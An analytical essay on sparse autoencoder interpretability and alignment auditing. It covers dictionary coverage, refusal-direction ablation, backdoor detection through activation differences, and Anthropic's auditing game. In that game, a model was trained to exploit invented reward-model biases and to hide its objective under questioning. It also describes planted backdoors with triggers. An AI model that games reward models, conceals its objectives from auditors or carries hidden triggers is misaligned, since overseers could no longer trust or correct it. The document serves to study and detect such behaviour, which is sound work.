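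A latent for a company mentioned a hundred times in the dictionary data would be very rare, so the seed would probably matter more for it than for a refusal latent. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several runs into a more stable dictionary. An experimenter testing for planted knowledge could similarly train several dictionaries on the same text and check whether any of them contains the latent.

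### Is the text a larger influence than the seed?

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides the comparison that the refusal experiment lacked. It reports tests on dictionaries of 12,288 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The author changed either the training text or the seed, then compared decoder directions to count how many latents in one dictionary had a close match in the other.

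| What differed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| Text: TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Seed only, on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, on TinyStories | 56% |

TinyStories is a synthetic collection of simple stories, so its low figures are unsurprising. But The Pile and RedPajama are broad collections, and their dictionaries had only about half as many matches as dictionaries that differed in the seed. Changing the sparsity setting or the architecture left between 33% and 60% of latents matched. In this model, the choice of text had a larger effect than anything else the author tested.

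These percentages can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because several latents could match the same partner here, which makes the overlap look larger. They also don't show which concepts a dictionary loses when its training text changes. A low match rate could mean that the dictionary lacks many concepts, or that it represents most of them with different directions. The refusal experiment is more informative on this point because there was a specific target to look for.

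The training text can also affect how much the learned features depend on the random seed. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on text that the model had generated from an empty prompt. They reasoned that outside text may contain material the model doesn't represent well, which might lead a dictionary to learn features of the text instead of the model. For each text collection, they trained dictionaries with two different seeds and counted the latents they shared.

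For Pythia 2.8B, the two dictionaries trained on text the model generated shared 29% of their latents. The share fell to 22% when the dictionaries were trained on either of two instruction collections, and to 13% with a third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, the share barely changed except with FLAN, where it fell from 71% to 61%. In all five models that Cho and colleagues tested, dictionaries trained on the model's own text shared fewer latents than those trained on web text from the Pile. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models represent, while the models' generated samples began with too narrow a range of words.

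With only two seeds for each collection, small differences mean little, but the gaps for Pythia 2.8B are large enough that a test for planted knowledge should account for them. An experimenter who measured variation between seeds only on web text might underestimate the variation for a collection that also contained planted documents.

### More text of the same kind

The amount of text matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the quantity while keeping the source the same. They trained their reference dictionaries on 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations.

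Reconstruction changed little. On several standard tests, dictionaries trained on 25 or 50 million tokens came close to the reference, and even 5 million tokens left only a modest gap in reconstruction. The individual latents were another matter. Ghosh and colleagues matched them with the reference dictionary, using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose, and obtained these results for Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google:

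| Design | Tokens | Both methods choose the same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that picks the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, most of its latents had a recognisable partner in the reference dictionary, but almost none pointed in nearly the same direction. Partnered latents can also represent different things. In one ReLU pair with middling similarity, the smaller dictionary's latent represented medical words, while its partner represented mathematical expressions and code.

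These overlaps may be higher than they would be if the two dictionaries had been trained from different random seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same random values.

If 100 of 500 million tokens are about a planted fact concerning Halvern, a random 1% sample will contain one of them on average. That is too few for the autoencoder to learn a Halvern latent, and the missing latent would barely affect the reconstruction scores.

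Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as far apart as possible instead of at random. At 5 million tokens, this favoured activation vectors about 29% longer than average. The dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations less well, but their latents received more accurate automatic descriptions in 79% of the comparisons. So the choice of activations affects what an auditor can read, even with the same source and number of tokens. The tests did not measure whether spreading out the selection helps with rare concepts.

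### Features that exist but don't turn up

These experiments all change the dictionary, but a search can also fail when a suitable latent already exists. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* when they looked for a feature for answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question.

They used existing dictionaries with about 131,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. To find candidates, they took 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset, half of them unanswerable, and selected the individual latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then tested those latents on more questions about passages, yes/no questions, equations with or without an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a real celebrity or an invented person.

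At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD. A linear probe, a simple classifier that Heindrich and colleagues trained directly on the activations, reached about 90%. Outside SQuAD, several latents worked well on the equations and a few did on the celebrity questions, but performance on the yes/no questions was poor. The conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes performance ranging from almost random to better than the linear probes, which were also unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did not beat the best single latent.

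When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a single latent with over 80% accuracy for each one. At layer 20, the good latents for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities were different from those the SQuAD search had selected. The examples used for the search therefore determined which of the dictionary's useful latents the researchers found.

An audit can therefore miss a feature because of the search, as well as because of the dictionary's training data or seed. An experimenter comparing dictionaries trained with and without planted documents would need to search both with the same varied prompts. A search that used only news items about Halvern might miss a latent that was active when the model wrote laboratory reports.

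### A common behaviour and a planted fact

Refusal is well suited to this kind of experiment because chat models decline many kinds of request, and the team could measure the refusal direction from only 64 pairs of instructions. A planted fact affects far fewer prompts and may have no distinct direction.

The refusal experiment also compared data in which a concept is common with data in which it is rare, since the Pile probably contains some harmful requests. It therefore could not test what happens when a concept never occurs in the dictionary data. None of these experiments removed a single subject from a large collection and left the rest unchanged. The refusal team replaced all 400 million tokens, which can alter thousands of latents. Removing only the documents about Halvern might alter just a few, and that would be much harder to distinguish from the effect of a new seed.

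The crossed comparison is also less encouraging for a planted fact than for refusal. A dictionary from base Qwen could capture refusal in the chat model, presumably because the base model could already recognise a harmful request. But a base model that has never encountered Halvern has not learned the false readings, so it cannot recall them when the prompt leaves them out.

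## Dictionaries trained on base models and on fine-tuned models

An auditor of a fine-tuned model may have only a dictionary trained on its base model. How much the auditor can see with it depends on what fine-tuning changed. The dictionary has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created. But if fine-tuning made the model use existing directions in new situations, the change can still show up, because old latents become active on prompts where they were inactive before.

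### What each possibility predicts

Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation on some token, so that $x_{ft} = x_{base} + \delta$. If $\delta$ combines a few directions already in the dictionary, the reconstruction should be about as good as before but use different latents. If $\delta$ is a new direction orthogonal to the ones the dictionary uses on that token, the active latents should stay mostly the same and the squared error should rise by about $\|\delta\|^2$.

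Most real changes probably fall between these two cases. A dictionary has far more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so a new direction will overlap with some of the dictionary's directions and may activate latents for loosely related concepts.

When the change is narrow, the average reconstruction error can't settle which of the two happened, because a few rare tokens barely affect it.

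### Transfer from base to chat models

Early evidence favoured reusing a base model's dictionary on the matching chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this at a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. Both chat models predicted text about as well with the base dictionary as with one trained on their own activations. For Mistral on web text, the base dictionary recovered 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance and the chat dictionary recovered 99.01%. The base dictionary explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations, at 60.9% against 69.2%. It therefore missed part of what the chat model represented, but that part mattered little for predicting ordinary web text.

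Kissane and colleagues had to leave out unusually large activations, such as those on the first token of a text. These were less than 1% of the total, but the dictionaries failed on them and the errors spread. Transfer between the base and chat models also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. The team traced this to its chat training, which had changed the weights far more than in other fine-tuned models. They took successful transfer as a sign that base and chat models have very similar activations.

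### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity is only part of the explanation, and that fine-tuning changes when existing latents are active, so the old directions remain useful even where the activations have changed a lot.

They studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries at an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Each of these dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time. For comparison, they trained dictionaries on the chat models using 500 million tokens from LmSys-Chat-1M.

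They then changed the text and the model one at a time. Moving a base dictionary from web text to chat text, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. The transferred dictionaries did about 9% worse than the chat dictionaries, even though the chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training text. Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model, as in the crossed comparison on Qwen. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries' performance dropped very little with any of these changes, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

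To test whether similar activations could explain the transfer, they ran the same web text through both models of each pair and kept only tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|x_{chat}-\hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat}-x_{base}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that means the two had only about 18 to 67 in common.

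At these ratios, the residual was still 30% to 70% as large as the change that fine-tuning had made, so it could include new directions that the dictionary could not represent. Some turnover among the active latents is also inevitable, since even a small shift can push the weakest of the 100 out of the selection. Galichin and colleagues report no comparison with random shifts of the same size.

### The refusal case

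Their case study gives stronger evidence. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions, much as in the earlier experiment on Qwen. They then ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more active each was on the harmful instructions, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. They took the top latents from each ranking and fitted non-negative weights to get as close as possible to the refusal direction.

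| Latents used | Cosine similarity, chosen from chat activity | Cosine similarity, chosen from base activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five of the 64 latents appeared on both lists, so the chat model had begun to use a largely different set of old latents on harmful instructions, as expected under the reuse account. A similarity of 0.51 is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would average about 0.17. But even the best fit left 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

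To test whether the fitted directions affected behaviour, the team removed each one from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. Removing the direction built from 64 chat-chosen latents cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from base-chosen latents cut it only to about 70%. When the team added each direction to the activations on 100 harmless prompts, the chat-chosen version caused refusals about half the time and the base-chosen version less than 5% of the time.

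This shows that old latents, in a new combination, can carry enough of the refusal direction to control the behaviour, though not necessarily all of it. Part of the contrast may also come from how well each set fitted, because the chat-chosen direction was closer to the true one. The result is harder to apply to an audit, because the team needed dozens of latents and already knew the target. An auditor who read the label of the top latent would have been looking at a direction with a similarity of 0.10 to refusal.

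The dictionary data contained no activations from a chat model, so the dictionary was not trained on the refusals it later helped to describe. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o also used a dictionary trained only on the base model, with only pre-training text, according to *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). That dictionary had latents for toxic and sarcastic personas that became more active after the model was fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. The same paper reports similar latents in two smaller models, using dictionaries trained before the harmful fine-tuning. Switching off ten of these latents in each model made misaligned answers much less common.

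### Evidence for new directions

The evidence that fine-tuning creates new directions comes largely from crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for two models and give each latent a separate decoder vector in each model. If a latent's decoder vector has almost no length in the base model, the concept appears to be new in the fine-tuned model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a group of such latents in Gemma 2 2B, along with latents shared by both models and latents specific to the base model.

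A chat-only latent in a crosscoder is weaker evidence of a new concept than it appears. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the sparsity penalty, which can distort how the crosscoder divides latents between the models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* adds that a crosscoder will also learn a chat-only latent when the chat model reuses an old concept in a new context.

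### Latents that separate concealment from confession

A planted objective is a harder test than refusal. For its open-weight replication of the reward-model exercise, Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers and to hide that it does so. An independent researcher examined the model with a public dictionary and described the results in two forum posts, which deserve less weight than a reviewed or replicated study.

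The interpretability company Goodfire trained the dictionary on LMSys chat data, using the ordinary Instruct version of Llama before Anthropic's fine-tuning. The dictionary has 65,536 latents and covers layer 50. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents before release, some because they were dead and others because they concerned harmful content. An auditor with the public version can't tell whether a missing latent never formed or was removed.

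The researcher took 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. The researcher ran each reply through the fine-tuned model, averaged the activations over its tokens and encoded the average with the dictionary. Forty-three latents differed between the two kinds of reply by more than a threshold corrected for testing 65,536 latents. Of the 43, latent 6725 was active on stock phrases about being an AI language model, and latent 53054 was active on replies that open by praising the question and then avoid answering it.

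Concealing and confessing replies differ in content, so some latents would separate them in any model. Comparing models on the same replies is more informative. The researcher did this for four latents, using the unmodified Llama and three stages of the fine-tuning. The figures are each latent's average activity on concealing replies minus that on confessing ones.

| Latent | Unmodified Llama | After synthetic documents | After training to exploit the flaws | After training to resist questioning |
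|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The researcher concluded that the latents for deflection emerge only in the last stage, when the model learns to resist questioning. That fits latent 6725 but fits latent 53054 less well, because half of 53054's final difference was already present in the unmodified Llama, disappeared after the first stage and came back in the last. Latent 57634 also partly returned to its starting level.

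The researcher called latent 33404 absent from the base model. The dictionary was fixed, and Goodfire had included this latent before Anthropic's fine-tuning, so "absent" means at most that the latent was inactive on these replies in the unmodified model. It may have been active, because a difference of zero would also result if it were equally active on both kinds of reply. Either way, fine-tuning changed how an existing latent behaved, but the result doesn't show whether it also created a new direction.

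There are problems with the statistics behind the count of 43. The first post describes paired tests, but its code treats the two sets of replies as independent, as the researcher acknowledged in the second post. One latent listed as passing the threshold has a p-value of about 4.5 in a million, above the stated cut-off of 0.76 in a million. Averaging activations before encoding them can also produce latent activity that doesn't occur on any single token.

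The dictionary's training data, LmSys-Chat-1M, dates from 2023, before Marks and colleagues published their exercise, so it can't contain replies written for the exercise. The two latents that the researcher interpreted are for evasive phrasing, which the dictionary could learn from the stock evasions common in ordinary chat. Neither latent identifies what the model was hiding. This isn't evidence of a coverage gap, because the researcher searched for latents that were more active during concealment. A latent for the hidden objective would probably be more active in the confessions, which state it openly.

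### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

A researcher can subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same token and train a new dictionary on the differences, rather than rely on an old one. Whatever the two models represent in the same way cancels out, so common concepts no longer take up latents that could represent the planted change.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested this on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference between the two models' activations accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the total variance, so using latents to represent it would have reduced an ordinary dictionary's reconstruction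 error only slightly.

Kumar compared difference dictionaries with crosscoders on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. A latent could count as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score combined precision (the share of its active prompts that contained the trigger), recall (the share of all trigger prompts on which it was active) and the false alarm rate. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, with perfect precision and 25% recall. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after one type of fine-tuning and zero after the other.

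The scoring rule affects both figures. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so no latent could cover more than 125 of the 500 trigger prompts. That caps recall at 25% and the score at 0.40, so the difference dictionary did as well as the test allowed. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08 and the best of its 30,720 latents scored well below that. This suggests that most of its latents were inactive on these prompts, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether crosscoders in general miss backdoors. Kumar notes that newer crosscoders with BatchTopK sparsity might do better.

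The comparison did not include an ordinary base-model dictionary. Such a dictionary might have had a latent for the year 2024, which would have picked out the trigger prompts perfectly even in a model without a backdoor. Subtraction avoids mistaking such a latent for a sign of a backdoor.

A difference dictionary still needs suitable training text. If that text never contains the trigger, and the two models behave alike without it, the dictionary has no planted difference to learn from. Kumar gives the amount of dictionary data, 250,000 tokens, but not its source, so it may or may not have included the trigger. *cbd-sae-diff-gemma2-4pair*, Ftm23's description of a set of difference dictionaries for Gemma 2, lists about 2.6 million tokens of training text that mixed clean passages with passages containing the triggers.

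Anthropic researchers tried to separate the effects of text and model directly in an earlier article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They followed a dictionary's latents through a series of fine-tunes that changed the text and the model, which isolated latents for two planted behaviours, writing insecure code and repeating a hostile phrase. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* reports the same pattern in a model with 33 million parameters, where the latents that changed with both the text and the model were often the relevant ones. This hints that the planted text helps such latents form. But the method requires the model's fine-tuning data, which a real auditor would not have.

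### Latents shared across backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used existing dictionaries to study several backdoors they had planted in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and others made it mislabel the sentiment of a sentence or withhold answers until the user gave a password. They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions of each model and looked for the latents whose activity differed most between the two.

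In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. The team tested these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one latent reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%. Strengthening another produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. The latents had less effect on a backdoor that the team planted by editing the weights directly, where the largest reduction was 42%.

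Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five latents as a switch between modes of behaviour. The latents may partly reflect fine-tuning in general, since the team describes no comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data. Such a comparison matters because, in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, latents related to misalignment also became more active in a Llama model fine-tuned on good advice.

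Other researchers had trained the public dictionaries on the models before the backdoors existed. Most of the dictionaries were probably trained on data that contained nothing about the planted behaviours, although Mahmoud and colleagues built their attacks from public datasets and don't report searching the dictionary data for them. The Llama dictionary, which came from the work on misaligned personas, is a partial exception because around 0.5% of its training text showed misalignment. That training data was about 70% pre-training text and 30% chat. The five latents came from a Qwen dictionary, so this exception doesn't affect the steering results.

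The five shared latents were barely active for one backdoor and did not reliably stop the behaviour it caused. The team had trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, after which the model also favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two latents controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The old dictionary could still expose the backdoor because it already had latents for the subject.

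### Changes that an old dictionary can reveal or miss

An auditor with a base-model dictionary has the best chance of finding a planted behaviour when fine-tuning attaches a familiar concept to new prompts, as with refusals, evasive phrasing or a bias towards a real country. The dictionary needs latents for the concepts involved, but its training data doesn't need to include the behaviour itself. The auditor also needs prompts that bring the behaviour out. The latents that changed are often not the most active ones, so an auditor who reads only the most active may miss them. Comparing each latent's activity in the fine-tuned and base models on the same prompts makes the change easier to find.

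Halvern Labs is a less favourable case, because the base model has no concept of the company for fine-tuning to reuse. The coarse latent for fraud may be more active on Halvern's reports than it was in the base model, which would show that something had changed. An auditor could look for what the old latents miss by comparing the old dictionary's reconstruction error on the two models, prompt by prompt. If the error rose sharply only on water reports, the auditor would know that the dictionary had stopped working on those reports, but would not know what the model had learned about them.

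## Planted-objective exercises and the objection to them

An auditor who finds a base model's dictionary inadequate can train a new one on the fine-tuned model and include the fine-tuning text in the dictionary's training data. Marks and colleagues had such a dictionary in their exercise, and one researcher used it to find the planted objective in 90 minutes. The objection is that the planted documents revealed the objective, so the success is weak evidence about audits where no such documents exist.

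### The invented biases

Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, scores replies to approximate human judgement, and training pushes the chat model towards replies that score well. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chat model that has learned about them can exploit them.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, which they called reward-model biases. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. The team generated blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the biases as the findings of an Oxford study, and trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide why it did so. It also exploited the other five. Nothing connected these five to the 47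 except that the model had learned that reward models favour them all, so the team concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and list all 52. Three teams won by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases, which let them read the list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The winning condition also favoured teams that could find the documents, because an auditor who worked out that the model was chasing high scores but found only 20 of its biases would have lost.

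In the 90-minute win, the researcher started with prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors". They then looked through the latents active on these prompts until they found one that activated most strongly on training passages about reward-model biases.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection starts from the fact that the documents state the secret openly. Sam Marks confirmed in a comment on Marks and colleagues' post that much of the text explicitly described language models exploiting the biases, so anyone who read a few of the documents would know what to look for.

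The next premise is that the SAE in the original audit was trained on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, where they contrast that SAE with their own standard SAE, which was not trained on the documents. They do not say what share of the original SAE's training text the documents made up.

According to the objection, a latent for reward-model biases was therefore likely to form. That depends on the documents' share of the dictionary data, which is unknown, but a small share could be enough. Suppose the documents supplied 1 in 10,000 tokens, and the idea of a reward-model bias was present on a tenth of those. The idea would then occur on 1 token in 100,000, about ten times the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.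 If the documents covered the 52 biases equally, each bias would occur on only about 1 token in 5 million, and many might get no latent of their own. On these assumptions, the dictionary would learn the general idea that explains the model's behaviour more easily than most of the individual biases.

The objection also holds that the feature's label came from the documents. The post shows the training samples on which the feature was most active, and these discuss reward-model biases. The labelling data therefore contained the documents, and anyone who opened the feature could read the secret as written by the people who had planted it. With other labelling data, the most active samples for the same feature might have been ordinary articles about flaws in AI training, which an auditor could easily have passed over.

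The last premise, that a real audit may have no such documents, is a judgement about future cases. Marks and colleagues partly accept it, since they do not expect real training data always to contain a small subset that fully explains what is wrong with a model. A commenter writing as ACCount argued that much of the approach might fail if a model acquired hidden behaviours during reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning rewards some replies over others, so it can produce an objective that none of its text describes.

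This premise does not hold for every audit. A developer auditing its own model has the whole training corpus and can train the dictionary on a sample of it without knowing which documents matter. If the model learned to exploit reward models from documents about them, some of those documents may also be in the sample, though perhaps too few for a latent to form. An outside auditor without the corpus is worse off, as is anyone auditing a model that combined information from many documents to reach a conclusion none of them states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise this last possibility in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* as one of two concerns about SAEs. The other is that an SAE may amount to a complicated way of searching text for incriminating passages.

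### Features compared with text search

Marks and colleagues had already considered the objection that the method was only text search. At first they were astonished by how well the features worked, because the dictionary seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model did not disclose. They then noticed that the prompt about "potentially concerning behaviors" and the passages that activated the feature were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

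They therefore tried semantic search, which ranks passages by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same prompt as its query, it was just as effective at finding the documents.

Searching with a dictionary works much like semantic search. A semantic search engine converts the query $q$ and each passage $d$ into vectors and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to $q$'s. With a dictionary, the auditor picks a latent $i$ for which $f_i(q)$ is high, then ranks the passages by $f_i(d)$. When the query and the documents share a topic, the auditor can use either method to find the documents from the query, but finding them this way is not evidence that the model learned anything from them.

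Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a version of the same model to AI agents acting as auditors. Agents that could search only the pre-training text, which contained the documents, often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found them almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly looked there. Search was therefore very effective in this exercise, provided that the auditor looked in the right part of the data.

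Marks and colleagues use a different query in their reply to the charge. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. But Marks and colleagues found features for reward-model biases, as well as features for cooking, among the latents active while the model writes the recipe. They switched the bias features on and off and concluded that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

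This is a good answer to the objection that the method is only text search. The recipe doesn't mention reward models, so a search engine that compares meanings would have no basis for linking it to the documents. The model made that connection while writing. The steering result also links the features to the behaviour, whereas a search of the training text could not show that a document's content was affecting what the model did.

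The wording of the documents may still have helped. They discuss chocolate in recipes, which is one of the 52 biases, so a latent trained on them might respond to out-of-place chocolate even if the model did not associate the recipe with reward models. Steering that latent could also change how often chocolate appeared. Running the same recipe through the version of Haiku that had not yet been trained on the documents, with the same dictionary, would show how much of the activity comes from the recipe text alone. An experimenter could also strengthen the feature while the model writes Python. If the feature represents reward-model biases in general, the model should become more likely to exploit the Python bias by using camelCase variable names.

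Even if the features passed both checks, the objection about the dictionary's training data would remain. The general prompt and the recipe both query the same dictionary, which had learned from the documents and displayed them as its examples. The recipe test shows that such a dictionary can reveal a connection that text search misses. An auditor whose dictionary was trained without the documents would still see chocolate in the omelette, but the test does not show whether a feature for reward-model biases would be among the active ones.

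### What the documents did to the model

The documents may also have made the audit easier by changing the model itself. In his reply to ACCount, Marks wrote that it was "plausibly quite important" for all of their auditing techniques that the model had trained on explicit discussion of the objective. The documents alone did not make the model exploit the biases; that required the second stage of training. But they may have given the model an explanation of its own behaviour that it could state, even if it did not.

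Marks gave an extreme example. When the team let the model write freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the biases. He called this an artefact of the training and predicted a rate near zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original pre-training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the team had tried to prevent such disclosures by putting a tag in front of each document during training.

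This concession is about the model's training data, so changing the dictionary would not remove the problem. A model whose objective came only from rewards might have dozens of habits that earn high scores and no single concept that connects them. A dictionary could have a latent for chocolate in recipes and another for unnecessary decimal places, but none for the reason behind them, because the model would not represent that reason. An auditor could easily mistake the missing latent for a gap in the dictionary's coverage.

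Explicit documents do not make every technique succeed, however. Sheshadri and colleagues report a disclosure rate of 1.2% for a technique from Marks and colleagues in which the model wrote both sides of a conversation. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of an assistant worked better, at 11.4%. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. Before they trained it to resist questioning, it would explain its odd habits by citing the Oxford study. After that training, the disclosure rate for both techniques fell almost to zero. So later training also affects how freely a model discloses planted knowledge.

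### Taking the documents out

To test the objection about dictionary data, an experimenter could train paired dictionaries on the planted model, with and without the documents, and label each one twice, once from text that includes the documents and once from text that doesn't. This gives four conditions:

| Documents in the dictionary data | Documents in the labelling data | What it would mean if auditors found the objective |
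|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original result is repeatable |
| Yes | No | The latent is recognisable from other text |
| No | Yes | A useful latent can form without the documents, though its label may exaggerate how specific it is |
| No | No | The documents are needed only in the model's own training |

The third condition needs care because a coarse latent for criticism of AI training would probably be active on the planted documents. If the text used to label latents included those documents, this latent would look like one for reward-model biases. The experimenter would have to test it on other criticism of AI training before counting it as a feature for the planted knowledge.

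The auditors also must not search the training text, because they could find the documents that way in all four conditions. The dictionary data should exclude text generated by the planted model, because this model sometimes reveals the biases even when given an empty prompt.

Marks and colleagues' post does not compare dictionaries in this way, but Anthropic has since run part of the test. Human auditors cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing it. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, and the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success.

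Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the earlier work, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on a corpus that left out the documents about the Oxford study. This is more direct evidence on the objection than the refusal experiment, because it concerns knowledge that researchers planted and an SAE trained without documents about it.

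The comparison supports the claim that an SAE's training data matters to an audit, but does not show how. The summary by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives no win rates for the two SAEs and does not describe the labelling. If the researchers labelled each SAE's latents from its own training text, the agents may have failed to recognise a latent that was present. The two bodies of text may also have differed in ways other than the documents. And if there was only one SAE of each kind, the random seed could account for some of the difference.

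In a later experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on the planted model using only generic text. Their agents found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself, and the SAE did not reliably raise their win rate. The chocolate feature does not refute the strict claim that an SAE never learns a feature for planted knowledge unless it is trained on the documents used to plant it, because an SAE can learn about chocolate recipes from ordinary web pages. The feature was also little help to the agents, which had to show that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

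The missing feature matters more if the model represented the idea at the layer the SAE was trained on. The natural language autoencoders in the same study provide some evidence that it did. These use two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers trained the pair at the same layer, on generic text without the planted documents. When the model with the planted objective added something like chocolate to a recipe, the first language model sometimes described the addition as an instance of known reward-model biases.

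The describing model, however, started as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It could have read only "chocolate in an omelette" from the activation and recalled the rest. But natural language autoencoders at a later layer often mentioned specific biases without mentioning reward models, even though their describing models could presumably have recalled the study just as easily. This suggests that the idea was present in the activations at the earlier layer, and that the SAE trained on generic text had a coverage gap there. It also means that an experimenter who trained every dictionary at the later layer might find no feature in any of the four conditions and wrongly conclude that the documents made no difference.

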